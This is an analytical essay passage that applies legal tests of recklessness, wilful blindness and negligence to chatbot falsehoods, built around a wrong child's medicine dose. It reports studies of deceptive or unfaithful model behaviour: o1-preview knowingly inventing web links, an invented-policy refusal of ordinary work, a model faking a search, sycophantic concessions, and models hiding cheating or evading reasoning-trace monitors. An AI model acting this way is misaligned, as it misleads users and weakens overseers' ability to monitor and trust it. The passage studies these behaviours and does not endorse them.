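GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, and its confidence from the first round was the best predictor of which ones. The effect of confidence was about ten times that of any other explanation the researchers tested, including the question's topic, wording and difficulty. They measured difficulty by how often GPT-4o got the question right over 20 runs with the options shuffled. On the curve relating confidence to declining, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline at about 77% confidence, and would decline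 about three times in four at 55%.

The comparison with difficulty is some evidence for the tracking condition, since it shows that the model was responding to more than how hard the questions were. It doesn't quite establish tracking, which requires the model's confidence to predict its errors among equally difficult questions.

GPT-4o also made fairly poor use of its confidence. It was right on 69.1% of the questions it still answered, only about five points higher than when it had to answer everything. It declined many questions it could answer correctly and still answered 13.4% of all questions wrongly. Its confidence had a discrimination score of 0.90, so GPT-4o could have used it to screen out far more errors. This is some evidence that a model can have a good signal of doubt and give it too little weight.

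Kumaran and colleagues changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B to test cause and effect. They took 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred a real answer to declining and 25 on which the preference was weak. The model had answered all 50 correctly, so the two groups didn't differ in accuracy. They averaged the activations in each group and subtracted one average from the other. This gave them a direction they could add to the activations to raise confidence or subtract to lower it.

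They then tried this on 500 other questions. Without any change, Gemma declined 28.2% of them. At the strongest settings, it declined 66.5% with its confidence lowered and 7.0% with its confidence raised. The effect was greatest in the middle layers, well before the output. These results show that changing something inside the model changes whether it answers, which a probe can't show.

It is less clear that the researchers changed the model's doubt. They chose their questions by comparing the model's confidence in its answer with its confidence in declining, so the direction they found may partly represent a tendency to pick the fifth option, for whatever reason. Their finding that 67% of the effect came from a shift of confidence between the fifth option and the real answers is nearly true by definition, because Gemma always chose the option with the highest probability and so declined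 whenever that was the fifth option. The results for GPT-4o don't have this problem, because the first round had no fifth option.

The evidence that confidence influences answers and the evidence that it tracks errors also come from different models. The researchers could change Gemma's activations but not GPT-4o's, and Gemma's confidence predicted its errors only weakly, with a score of 0.62. A charge of recklessness requires a single signal that both tracks errors and influences answers in the same model. An intervention can also push a network into a state it would never reach by itself. And a direct effect on multiple-choice answers doesn't prove that doubt would lead a model to add "I'm not sure" to a sentence about medicine.

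An investigator with access to the parent's chatbot could do a more specific test by repeating the decision with one internal state changed, which is impossible with a human defendant. With the original conversation, the same version of the model and a record of the random choices, they could reproduce the reply and then gradually raise the suspected doubt signal. If a small increase made the model add a caveat, the signal could affect its wording but had been too weak to change this reply. If no increase changed the reply, the model probably had no usable doubt to disregard.

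### Whether the model could have hedged

A model's behaviour on similar questions is the best evidence of whether it could have hedged. In the last part of their study, Kumaran and colleagues told models to decline whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold that ranged from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o declined more as the threshold rose, and its remaining answers became more accurate. It was also cautious, as likely to decline as to answer when it was 80% confident in an answer and the threshold was only about 46%.

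GPT-4o did this without the special training that He and colleagues needed for their model, so it could hold back on request. Gemma hardly responded to the same instructions, declining less than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then wrote 20 paraphrases of the instructions. At a threshold of 100%, Gemma declined more than 80% of questions with 13 of the paraphrases, and every question with the best one.

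So someone who tried only the first wording might conclude that Gemma was incapable of holding back. A long search can mislead too, because it may find a strange prompt that makes almost any model hedge. A person could have acted otherwise if a small, ordinary change in the situation would have led him to, and it seems fair to apply the same standard to a model. The investigator might add "Are you sure?" to the parent's question, or say that the child weighs less than most. If the chatbot often hedges after such changes, it could have hedged in the original conversation.

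Kalai and colleagues argue that models learn to guess in training because tests reward guessing. Their account explains why a model with this ability might rarely use it, but doesn't show that the ability is missing.

### Doubts that a model puts into words

It is much easier to ask the chatbot how sure it was. Kumaran and colleagues showed each model the question again with its earlier answer and asked it to choose one of ten descriptions, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings agreed only loosely with the confidence the researchers had calculated from the token probabilities, with a correlation between about 0.3 and 0.4, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

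In all four models, the stated confidence ratings were worse than the token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. But the ratings helped predict which questions a model would decline, even after the researchers controlled for the token probabilities. The ratings therefore seem to contain information that the probabilities leave out.

The researchers looked for a common source of the stated ratings and the calculated confidence in Gemma's activations just before it answered. A probe there explained 39% of the variation in the ratings and 58% in the confidence, but much of what it detected about one was unrelated to the other. At the end of the question, before the options appeared, a probe could predict almost none of the variation in either. In this model, at least, the doubt arose as it compared the possible answers. It is unclear when doubt would arise with an open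 question such as the parent's, which lists no doses to compare.

A model's later statement about its confidence, like a defendant's testimony, can be informative, but the model produces it in a separate step, with its finished answer already in context. If asking the chatbot produces the reply that the dose was a guess, the question may have raised the doubt. If the reply is that it was certain, the model may only be favoring its own answer, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' results on models' trust in their own replies suggest. A doubt that the model wrote in a reasoning trace before answering would be better evidence of when it arose.

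### Reckless states in human brains

Brain scans are a much less precise way to distinguish levels of culpability. Vilares, Wesley and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting the knowledge–recklessness distinction in the human brain*, scanned 40 people while they decided whether to carry a suitcase through a checkpoint. On each trial, participants saw between one and five suitcases, exactly one of which held contraband. If they agreed, they would carry one picked at random. With one suitcase, they knew they would be carrying contraband, which the researchers treated as knowledge under the Model Penal Code. With five, they knew there was a 20% risk, which the researchers treated as recklessness.

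They also varied the chance of a search at the checkpoint. Half the participants learned this chance before seeing the suitcases, and the other half learned it afterwards. For the first half, a classifier used the scans to tell the one-suitcase situation from the five-suitcase situation with 71% accuracy and a discrimination score of 0.789. Accuracy was about 80% when the comparison was with three suitcases instead of five. With two suitcases, where the risk was 50%, accuracy was 55%, which was not significantly better than chance.

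For the participants who saw the suitcases first, the classifier was right 32% of the time, worse than tossing a coin, although the pictures on the screen were the same. So changing the order of the information was enough to make the method fail.

Vilares and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their results. Their sample was small and local, nobody risked prison, and participants were told the exact odds, which real smugglers seldom know. A defendant would almost always be scanned after the crime, and nobody knows whether a later scan could recover an earlier state of mind. They call it "absurd" to suggest that classifying brain data could replace a judgement about a defendant's mental state. Still, people need some help with that judgement. In an earlier study that they cite, people reading descriptions of crimes confused knowing and reckless states about 45% of the time.

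A model is in some ways easier to study than a brain, because researchers can record all of its activations as it answers, repeat the conversation, and change one part of the network at a time. But Vilares and colleagues used the scans to compare certainty with awareness of a risk. They left for future studies the comparison between recklessness and negligence, which matters more for the chatbot.

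The suitcase experiment has better labels for uncertainty than most probes do, because someone who sees five suitcases and is told that one holds contraband must be unsure which one it is. Most probes use labels that record whether a model's answer was wrong, but a model can give a wrong answer without registering any doubt, or guess correctly.

### How much a detector could prove

Suppose researchers test a doubt detector on 1,000 false answers, and the model registered doubt about 300 of them. The detector has a sensitivity of 80%, so it flags 240 of those 300. Its specificity is also 80%, so it wrongly flags 140 of the other 700. Of its 380 flags, 240, or 63%, are correct.

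Whether 63% is enough depends on the type of case. In an ordinary American civil claim, the plaintiff has to show that a fact is more likely true than not, and a flag would meet that standard. A public official suing for defamation has to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a more demanding standard. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and as Vilares and colleagues point out, this applies to the mental state as well as the act. Courts don't attach percentages to the two higher standards, so the table's 75% and 95% are only illustrative.

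| Evidence | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share right | Highest standard met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector, with doubt in 300 of 1,000 answers | 240 | 140 | 63% | More likely than not |
| One detector, with doubt in 100 of 1,000 answers | 80 | 180 | 31% | None |
| Two independent detectors that agree, with doubt in 300 | 192 | 28 | 87% | Clear and convincing |
| Three independent detectors that agree, with doubt in 300 | 154 | 6 | 96% | Beyond reasonable doubt |

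The same detector fails the lowest standard if doubt is rare among false answers, because most of its flags are then false alarms. An expert witness who quoted only the two 80% figures would leave out how common doubt is among false answers, which a court needs to know.

Combining detectors helps a great deal only if their errors are independent. Two probes that read the same activations would often be wrong together. Token probabilities and stated confidence look like a better pair because they are only weakly correlated, but a correlation of 0.3 to 0.4 still means some overlap. If each were as good as the invented detector, the pair could therefore give at most the 87% in the table.

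That detector's 80% sensitivity and specificity may be optimistic. If its scores formed two bell curves of equal width, one for answers with doubt and one for answers without, those rates would correspond to a discrimination score of about 0.88. Semantic entropy scored 0.79, at which both rates would fall to about 72% and only 52% of the flags would be right. That score also measures how well semantic entropy finds errors, not how well it finds which errors carried doubt.

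A flag is also evidence only about whether the doubt was present. The investigator would need other evidence that the doubt was about this answer, that it could affect the wording, and that the model could have hedged.

All these figures assume that somebody knows which of the 1,000 false answers carried doubt, but an answer key doesn't contain that information. Researchers could create the doubt themselves, as in the suitcase experiment. For example, they could give a model one document that states a dose clearly and another that says the dose is equally likely to be either of two amounts, then check whether the detector distinguishes the two cases. But the chatbot's doubt about the parent's question came from a gap in what it had learned, and a detector that works for doubt about a document might not detect that kind of doubt.

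## Fabrication, unchecked answers and the border with knowledge

A detector might show that a model registered doubt about an answer, but doubt comes in degrees. A speaker who thinks his answer has a 45% chance of being wrong is taking a risk. If he thinks the chance is 95%, he is close to saying something he knows to be false, and somewhere between the two the law starts to treat him as knowing that it is false.

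### High probability and wilful blindness

Under section 2.02(7) of the *Model Penal Code*, a person who is aware that a fact is highly likely counts as knowing it, unless he actually believes it isn't so. When the charge concerns a false statement, the relevant fact is that the statement is false. A speaker therefore counts as knowing that his statement is false if he is aware that it is highly likely to be false and doesn't actually believe it.

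Marcus, in *Model Penal Code section 2.02(7) and willful blindness*, quotes the drafters' description of a person who is aware that a fact probably exists but "does not determine whether the fact exists or does not exist". Delaware has enacted section 2.02(7) almost word for word, as Justia's *Knowledge of high probability* (2025) shows. Missouri left it out, and in *State v. Nations* (1984) a Missouri court reversed the conviction of a disco owner who had hired a sixteen-year-old dancer. The evidence showed at most that the owner had refused to find out the dancer's age. In the opinion, which Open Casebook reproduces, the court noted that Missouri's definition of knowledge excludes people who deliberately avoid learning a fact, and concluded that the owner had been reckless. Under the Code's rule, the same refusal could have counted as knowledge.

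The Code gives no figure for a high probability, but the 45% chance that the parent's chatbot had the dose wrong is surely too low to qualify. An answer with many parts is more likely to contain an error somewhere. Suppose a model is 60% sure of each of five details in a reference (author, title, journal, year and first page). If its errors are independent, the whole reference has only about an 8% chance of being right. A model that is only reckless about each detail could then count as knowing that the reference is wrong, provided it registers the combined figure as well as the separate ones.

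In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), reproduced on FindLaw, the U.S. Supreme Court set a stricter test for wilful blindness, which means suspecting that something is true and deliberately avoiding confirmation. SEB, a French company, had patented a deep fryer whose outside stays cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought one in Hong Kong, where it carried no American patent marking, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, without telling him it was a copy. He failed to find SEB's patent and cleared the design.

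SEB had to prove that Pentalpha knew of the patent. The appeals court thought it was enough that Pentalpha had deliberately disregarded a known risk. The Supreme Court disagreed, because that describes recklessness. Wilful blindness requires the defendant to believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take "deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact". Pentalpha still lost, because the court could see no reason for withholding information from the lawyer except to be able to plausibly deny knowledge if someone sued.

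Justice Kennedy dissented. He thought wilful blindness isn't knowledge, since a person can see a high probability that something is true and still conclude that it isn't. (Section 2.02(7) makes an exception for that person, but the majority's two requirements don't.) He also doubted that the wilfully blind are always as blameworthy as those who know, because their blame may depend on why they chose to stay blind.

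Ordinary people find this border hard to see. In *Sorting Guilty Minds* (2011), Shen, Hoffman and colleagues had 201 American adults each read thirty short stories in which a man called John causes some harm. In one, he drops planks on a bike trail and two cyclists crash. With definitions of the Code's four levels and of blameless conduct in front of them, the readers chose the category that fitted John's state of mind. They got 78% of the purposeful stories right and 88% of the blameless ones, but only 50% of the knowing, 40% of the reckless and 48% of the negligent ones. Guessing would have got 20%. Nine criminal law professors sorted the stories with 84% accuracy, so the stories weren't hopelessly vague.

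In separate experiments, readers decided how severely to punish John. Without definitions, they punished knowing and reckless conduct significantly differently in only six of the thirty storylines, and in one of those six they punished recklessness more. Giving them the definitions didn't help much. But all the stories were about the results of John's actions, whereas the falsity of a statement is a circumstance. Shen and colleagues think knowing a circumstance is a simpler idea than knowing a result, so people may be better at telling knowing from reckless conduct when the case involves a false statement. It isn't safe to assume that they are, or that a program sorting a model's answers is.

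### Invented references

OpenAI has tried such sorting with o1-preview, a model released in September 2024 that writes a long reasoning trace before it answers. OpenAI had an older model, GPT-4o, read the traces together with the final answers and look for deception, meaning that o1-preview knowingly gave false information or left out something crucial. GPT-4o was 92% accurate on a small internal set of deceptive and honest examples. OpenAI then ran it on the responses to about 100,000 artificial prompts and grouped the reasons GPT-4o gave for its flags.

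OpenAI's *o1 system card*, a safety report, contains the first set of results. OpenAI (2024) published a second set in December with the finished o1.

| Reason for the flag | o1-preview, September | o1, December |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional hallucination | 389 (0.38%) | 43 (0.04%) |
| Unintentional hallucination | 183 (0.18%) | No such category |
| Overconfident answer | 18 (0.02%) | No such category |
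| Invented policy | No such category | 91 (0.09%) |
| Other | 221 (0.22%) | 46 (0.04%) |
| All flags, from 102,443 responses | 811 (0.79%) | 180 (0.17%) |

A hallucination counted as "intentional" if the trace contained some evidence that the model was aware of making the information up. This happened mainly when someone asked for articles, books or websites that the model couldn't look up. An "invented policy" is a nonexistent rule that the model follows. In one case, o1 refused to draft a study plan for a university application because it decided this would be cheating. OpenAI doesn't regard that as deception as such, and it looks more like a mistake about the rules.

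The fall from 389 to 43 is encouraging, but the two figures are only roughly comparable. The categories changed, and the December description of the method still refers to responses from o1-preview. Despite its 92% accuracy, GPT-4o may have missed many deceptive answers, though it can't have wrongly flagged 8% of ordinary ones, since that would have produced more than 8,000 flags. OpenAI also tested only whether GPT-4o could tell deceptive answers from honest ones, which is easier than distinguishing a model that knew its answer was false from one that only doubted it.

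How an example is classified depends on a close reading of the trace. In one, a user discussing brownie recipes asked o1-preview for more references. The model wrote in its trace that "the model cannot retrieve actual URLs, so should format plausible ones", then supplied a dozen links that don't exist. This is about as close to showing knowledge as a trace gets. A specific, invented web address will very probably lead nowhere, and if the model registered that, section 2.02(7) applies.

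Giving someone a list of sources also implies some basis for thinking they exist. The model had just written that it couldn't retrieve them. Even if one of the links had happened to work, the model would still have claimed a basis it lacked, which section 526 of the Restatement treats as a separate ground of fraud.

The December example is weaker. A user asked o1 to cite papers about X-ray detectors, and it listed several, including one that OpenAI couldn't find in a quick search. OpenAI says the trace suggests that the model knew it couldn't find references. But OpenAI printed only part of the trace, which contains just the model's plan to provide references and the references themselves. That excerpt is equally consistent with o1 believing that it was remembering real papers.

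The smallest category, "overconfident answers", is the closest to recklessness. In OpenAI's example, o1-preview had to find a word that fitted six clues. It chose "Magic", wrote in its trace that it couldn't be sure, considered "Battle" and "Hope" as well, and then told the user that "Magic" fitted every clue. OpenAI found only 18 such answers and 389 intentional hallucinations, but these counts don't show that knowing falsehoods are more common than reckless ones. GPT-4o had been told to look for knowing deception, so it probably missed many answers that left out the model's doubts.

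Later figures from OpenAI mostly cover a broader category. *Introducing GPT-5*, its August 2025 announcement, reports that deception fell from 4.8% of responses for o3, an earlier reasoning model, to 2.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning, on conversations representative of real ChatGPT use. These figures are not comparable with o1's 0.04% because they include lying about completed work as well as making things up. OpenAI also removed the images from a set of questions about charts. o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. The test is useful because a model that describes a chart it never received has no basis for its answer, although it might still fail to notice that the chart is missing.

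In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reports that 4.5% of the claims made by GPT-5's reasoning version were incorrect when the model could browse the web, compared with 12.7% for o3. The lower rate doesn't show how many of the remaining errors the model suspected.

### A search that never happens

Suppose the parent's chatbot had a search tool and registered that its dose was doubtful, but stated the dose flatly without searching. This looks like wilful blindness, since one search would probably have found the right dose.

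Under the *Model Penal Code*, a failure to act is a basis for liability on its own only if the law defining the offence says so or some other law imposes a duty. Here the chatbot did act, by stating a dose, and its failure to search is evidence of its state of mind when it did so. Both parts of the *Global-Tech* test are still hard to meet. A 45% chance of error isn't a high probability, so the chatbot would need to have been much less sure of its answer to meet the first part. For the second, merely not searching is the "deliberate indifference" that the Supreme Court said was not enough.

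A model may skip a search for ordinary reasons. It may have been instructed to save time or money, or it may have learned to answer such questions before it had the tool. To show avoidance, an investigator would need evidence that the model skipped the search because of what it might find. It would be strong evidence if the model wrote in its trace that a search could contradict the answer. So would behaviour like Pentalpha's, for instance if the chatbot asked a second program to confirm that the dose was common without mentioning that the patient was four years old.

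Without such evidence, the investigator could compare the model's behaviour across many conversations. Suppose that, when it is very doubtful, the model searches 80% of the time if the user has no stake in the answer, but only 20% of the time if the user has said which answer they hope for. A search takes the same effort in both cases, so effort can't explain the difference, but the prospect of an unwelcome result might. If the model searched 20% of the time in both cases, it would look careless or lazy, and *Global-Tech* would not apply.

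OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web tool to do a sum and then answered as though it had searched. OpenAI classed this behaviour, which it calls "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", as deceptive and later tested GPT-5.4 for it. It traced the behaviour to a fault in training that rewarded superficial use of the tool. The user gets the false impression that the model checked its answer, which is a misstatement about the basis of the answer. This resembles avoiding knowledge, but a model that does it to earn a reward isn't necessarily trying to stay ignorant.

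Pentalpha had a motive to stay ignorant, because knowledge of the patent would have made it liable. A model has no obvious motive of this kind, but it would have a similar incentive if its developers penalised answers that contradict its trace and let unchecked guesses through, since that training would reward it for not checking.

### Giving way to the user

In another version of the case, the chatbot starts with the right dose, 5 millilitres. The parent replies that this sounds wrong and that she thought it was 10. The chatbot apologises and says that the dose is 10.

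Models often back down like this when challenged. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban and colleagues (2023) challenged the answers of ten models on seven classification tasks. The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by 17%. Those models are now old, and the result doesn't show what they "thought" when they changed their answers.

A parent's objection is evidence that the dose is wrong. Suppose that parents object to 10% of right doses and 40% of wrong ones. A model that was 80% sure of its dose should drop to 50% after an objection, and would have good reason to withdraw it. A model that was 95% sure should drop only to about 83%, so it should still favour its first answer. If it endorses the parent's dose anyway, it makes a claim that, by its own estimate, has at most a 17% chance of being right. That claim is very probably false, and section 2.02(7) would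 treat the model as knowing that it is false.

But models don't update as neatly as this. In an experiment that Kumaran and other colleagues published in 2025, models answered a question, received advice from another model, and could then change their answers. They gave opposing advice far more weight than they should have, though they changed their answers less often when they could see their first one. Such a model may really have come to favour 10 millilitres, in which case its concession is sincere and its fault is being too easily persuaded.

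An investigator therefore has to find out which dose the model favoured after the objection. Measuring its confidence before the objection isn't enough, and neither is asking again in a new conversation, because both leave out the objection's effect. Token probabilities or a probe, read when the model concedes, would be more direct. The investigator could also present the same objection from a different source. If the model holds to 5 millilitres when the doubt appears in an anonymous note, but drops it when the user raises it, then it is responding to the user's displeasure rather than to the evidence. Abbott and Sarch's test of dispositions suggests a third check, which is to give the model a task that depends on the dose, such as working out how long a bottle will last. If the model apologises but then calculates with 5 millilitres, it still favours that dose.

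### Admissions in reasoning traces

All three cases would be much easier with a written admission. If the trace contains "I am not sure, but I will give a plausible one", the doubt came before the answer and concerned that specific answer. It was also available to the model, because the trace is part of the model's input when it generates the reply. The chatbot's alleged admission in *Starbuck v. Google*, a defamation suit, is weaker evidence because it came in reply to a user's questions.

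Still, the words in the trace need interpreting. "Plausible" might mean "invented to look right" or "the most likely one I can remember". "I am not sure" may be just a stock phrase, which an investigator can test by changing it to "I am certain". If the model's later behaviour never changes, even when someone asks how sure it is, the phrase was probably a stock one. If the model then checks or hedges less, the phrase carried information that the model uses.

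Traces also leave out things that influenced the answer. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time.

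Reasoning traces can be inaccurate about why a model gave an answer, even when nobody has planted a hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models whether X was greater than Y and, separately, whether Y was greater than X. The models sometimes answered yes to both, with a plausible argument each time. The rate of these contradictions ranged from 13% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning turned on. Neither study was about doubt, and newer models may behave differently, but both give reason not to treat a trace as a full record of why a model answered as it did.

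For this reason, a missing admission proves much less than an admission does. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 false answers involved a doubt that the model could have used, and that the model writes the doubt down in 25% of those cases and writes something similar as boilerplate in 2% of the rest. Then 75 of the 89 apparent admissions are real, so an admission raises the probability of doubt from 30% to 84%. Of the 911 answers without an admission, 225 still involved a doubt, so the absence of an admission lowers the probability only from 30% to 25%.

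Models may be writing such things down less often. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is harder to monitor through its traces than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as saying that monitorability was significantly lower across most output lengths.

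OpenAI based these findings largely on tests in which it instructed Astra to evade its monitors, and it reports that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. Some incriminating sentences may therefore be missing because Astra did less wrong. OpenAI also found no sign of Astra hiding its reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and infers that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Recalling a dose and making up a reference are both such tasks.

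Training can also stop a model from admitting to a behaviour without stopping the behaviour. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its reasoning trace revealed an intention to cheat on coding tasks. The model learned to keep cheating without writing about it. If a developer penalised statements like "I am not sure of the reference, but I will give a plausible one", the model might likewise stop writing them and still invent references.

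Access to the trace is also a problem. ChatGPT showed o1's users a summary of the trace written by a separate model, so a parent who saw no sign of doubt in the summary couldn't conclude that the full trace contained none. And if a model wrote down only 5% of its usable doubts, with the other figures unchanged, finding no admission even in the full trace would lower the probability of doubt only from 30% to 29%.

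## Negligence: what the model should have recognised

A reasoning trace can't contain a doubt that the model never had. Suppose the parent asks the same question, but this time the chatbot is 97% confident in its dose. It names the same dose ten times out of ten, and its token probabilities show no sign of uncertainty, but the dose is still wrong. The chatbot had no doubt worth mentioning, so it wasn't reckless. It may have been negligent, if it should have recognised that it could be wrong.

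### Confident errors on questions a model can answer

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such errors in seven open models from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families. They kept only the factual questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, so ignorance couldn't explain a later mistake. When they asked the same questions after a different introduction, the models got some of them wrong. In one introduction, the user wrote like a child who needed help with a school project. The other, which had deliberate spelling mistakes, described two students who only had to pass a test.

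The study measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by the gap between the two likeliest tokens, and by semantic entropy. The cut-off for each measure was the one that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers fell on the certain side. The same confident errors tended to recur, so they weren't just random slips. For Llama on one set of trivia questions, the confident errors under the two introductions overlapped by 27%, compared with about 4% for errors picked at random.

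Highly certain errors also occurred without the odd introductions. *HACK*, a follow-up by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), used 56 prompts that were more ordinary, and 9 to 43% of the errors on known questions were still highly certain. The team included everyone who wrote the first paper, so this isn't an independent replication. Confident errors were also rare as a share of all answers. Under such prompts, Mistral wrongly answered about 5% of the trivia questions it knew, and about 18% of those errors were certain by token probability, or roughly 9 in every 1,000 known questions.

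The models seem to have had the knowledge. Shifting a model's activations in a direction associated with correct answers corrected 16 to 21% of the errors on known trivia questions, but only 5 to 6% of the errors on questions the model had never got right.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports a related failure in newer models. The researchers wrote descriptions that fitted two scientists, then added a fact that ruled out one of them. For example, a description that suited both Albert Einstein and Edward Witten ended by saying that this person never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model whether each man had received the prize. With little thinking time, GPT-5.2 chose the wrong scientist in 11.8% of 2,925 questions, and in 58% of those errors it had answered both separate questions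 correctly. On a small Llama model, semantic entropy hardly detected the errors, with a discrimination score of 0.53.

Whether an error counts as free of doubt depends partly on how doubt is measured. In *HACK*, methods that rely on measured certainty missed many of the confident errors, while probes of the model's activations caught more of them. An investigator should therefore try a probe before ruling out recklessness.

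All these errors concern facts the model could produce under other conditions, so they are good candidates for negligence. A chatbot that learned the wrong dose from its training text and gives it every time is harder to fault. It may be more like a nurse who trusted a misprint in a reputable textbook.

### What it was feasible to recognise

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes defining a negligent falsehood as a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false, where "it should have been feasible for an AI system to understand this". A statement that is more than 50% likely to be true can still be unacceptable if its wording suggests much more confidence than it deserves. So the dose stated flatly at 55% might qualify, as might the one at 97%.

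The negligence test does not depend on why the system made the statement or what, if anything, it believed. Evans and colleagues worry that a rule against saying what one disbelieves would give developers an incentive to build systems that believe convenient falsehoods. A rule against recklessness similarly gives them an incentive to train models not to register doubt, and a negligence standard removes that incentive.

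The system may have lacked the information it needed to recognise the error. The test covers only what the system could easily reach at the time, not facts that came to light later. If the manufacturer changed the strength of the medicine an hour before the parent asked, and nobody had announced it, the chatbot wasn't negligent. If the developer should have given the system the information, Evans and colleagues would plausibly hold the developer responsible, as if the system had known.

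The system may also have been too weak to spot the error. Evans and colleagues do not judge a system by its own ability, because a company could then avoid blame by releasing a weak one. They suggest comparing its statement with what similar systems would say in the same situation. In their example, a system that sells hats claims that the hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one kind. The claim is negligent if almost all other systems in that business would have said something significantly more truthful, or "I don't know".

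They see two problems with judging a system by comparing it with similar ones. A new field may have no similar systems. And if all the systems in a field have similar incentives, they may all make the same false claims, so none would look negligent by comparison. The evaluators could build their own system for comparison, but doing this for many fields would be expensive.

Their alternative is a benchmark. Human evaluators, who may use AI tools, score a statement's accuracy from 0 to 1, and so does a group of AI systems trained to predict such scores. The statement is negligent if both scores fall below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the evaluators, who have looked up the right dose, give the chatbot's answer 0.02. If the benchmark systems give it 0.30, the answer is negligent. If they give it 0.90, current systems couldn't have been expected to catch the error, so the answer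 is false but not negligent. Somebody still has to decide how capable the benchmark systems should be, and that decision largely determines which errors count as negligent.

Recent results suggest that shared errors are less of a worry for facts than for tone. *HACK* found that when two models both knew the answers, their errors overlapped by only 9 to 16%. Of the 2,925 questions that Hu and colleagues asked, 1,489 caused a failure in at least one of the eight combinations of model and setting, but only ten caused a failure in all eight. Another model would therefore often have avoided the error. Models are more likely to share an unqualified tone, because nearly all developers use tests that reward guessing. If a chatbot were judged against other chatbots, it could be found negligent for giving the wrong dose but not for leaving out a caveat.

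### Comparators that disagree

Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, would compare a model with a reasonable human in the same field instead. This standard can be stricter than average behaviour, since the average driver occasionally texts at the wheel and a reasonable driver doesn't. Rane considers the type of mistake as well as the number, and asks whether a person could have understood the mistake and limited the damage. By that measure, a slightly rounded dose would be a better mistake than a dose no pharmacist would ever suggest.

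One of Rane's cases is *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837). A man built a haystack near his neighbour's land, heard repeated warnings that it might catch fire, and said he would chance it. It burned, and the fire spread to the neighbour's cottages. His lawyers argued that he had used his best judgement, even if it wasn't very good. The court still held him to the standard of a prudent man. Evans and colleagues similarly refuse to excuse a system for being weak.

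The *Model Penal Code* makes slightly more allowance for the individual. Its standard is the care a reasonable person would have taken "in the actor's situation". That situation was meant to include blindness or a sudden heart attack, but not intelligence or temperament. By analogy, a missing search tool looks like part of a chatbot's situation, while a habit of sounding sure looks like temperament.

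The table takes three ways in which the dose could be wrong and gives a rough judgement of who would have avoided the error.

| Why the dose is wrong | Careful pharmacist | Most peer models | Same model, more time | Same model, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot slips in converting milligrams to millilitres | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Most web pages still give a dose that official guidance has replaced | Yes | No | No | Probably |
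| The parent pastes in a long leaflet with a correction on page 31, and the leaflet isn't online | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The comparators give the same result only for the arithmetic slip. A pharmacist follows changes in guidance, but models that learned from the same web pages may have learned the same outdated dose, and thinking longer won't correct it. In the leaflet case, a pharmacist with a minute to spare would use the dosing table at the front, while most models would read every page.

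More time to think doesn't always help either. When Hu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 more time, its error rate fell from 23.9% to 6.2%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose slightly, from 2.5% to 3.2%. Supplying the facts worked much better. With both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight combinations made no errors. Comparison with a better-equipped model is therefore a very demanding standard, because almost any factual error can be avoided with the right document.

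How much checking to expect should depend on what is at stake, as with the threshold for answering. It is reasonable to expect one search before a model gives a child's dose, but not before every remark about a film. For the parent's question, it seems best to use the comparators for different purposes. The comparison with a pharmacist shows how much care the question deserves, which here includes checking current guidance. The comparisons with peer models and with the same model under better conditions show whether the chatbot could have taken that care. If the chatbot had a search tool, giving the outdated dose was negligent. If its developer had given it no tool, it could still have said that guidance changes and that the parent should check the label.

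### Doubt that training removed

A model may also lack doubt (in whatever sense it can have any) because post-training removed it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured this loss of calibration in six models and cite reports of it going back to 2022, including one from OpenAI about GPT-4. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that the loss continues because developers generally don't measure calibration, and training improves what they do measure.

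*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* reports that Mistral's errors were more confident after it was trained to follow instructions. In the base version, about a fifth of the errors on known questions had a token probability of at least 0.5. In the instruction-trained version, about a fifth had a probability of at least 0.9.

Models can be overconfident even before post-training. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers made models more overconfident, but that the base models were already badly overconfident on mathematics, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy above 0.3. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning harmed calibration in a small Qwen model, but that further training on example answers could restore it.

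Outsiders can rarely compare the newest models with their base versions, so the evidence about them is less direct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on one narrow task, judging an author's age. In five of them, stated confidence was not a useful guide to whether the answer was right. This shows that those models reported their confidence poorly, but it doesn't establish that post-training was the cause.

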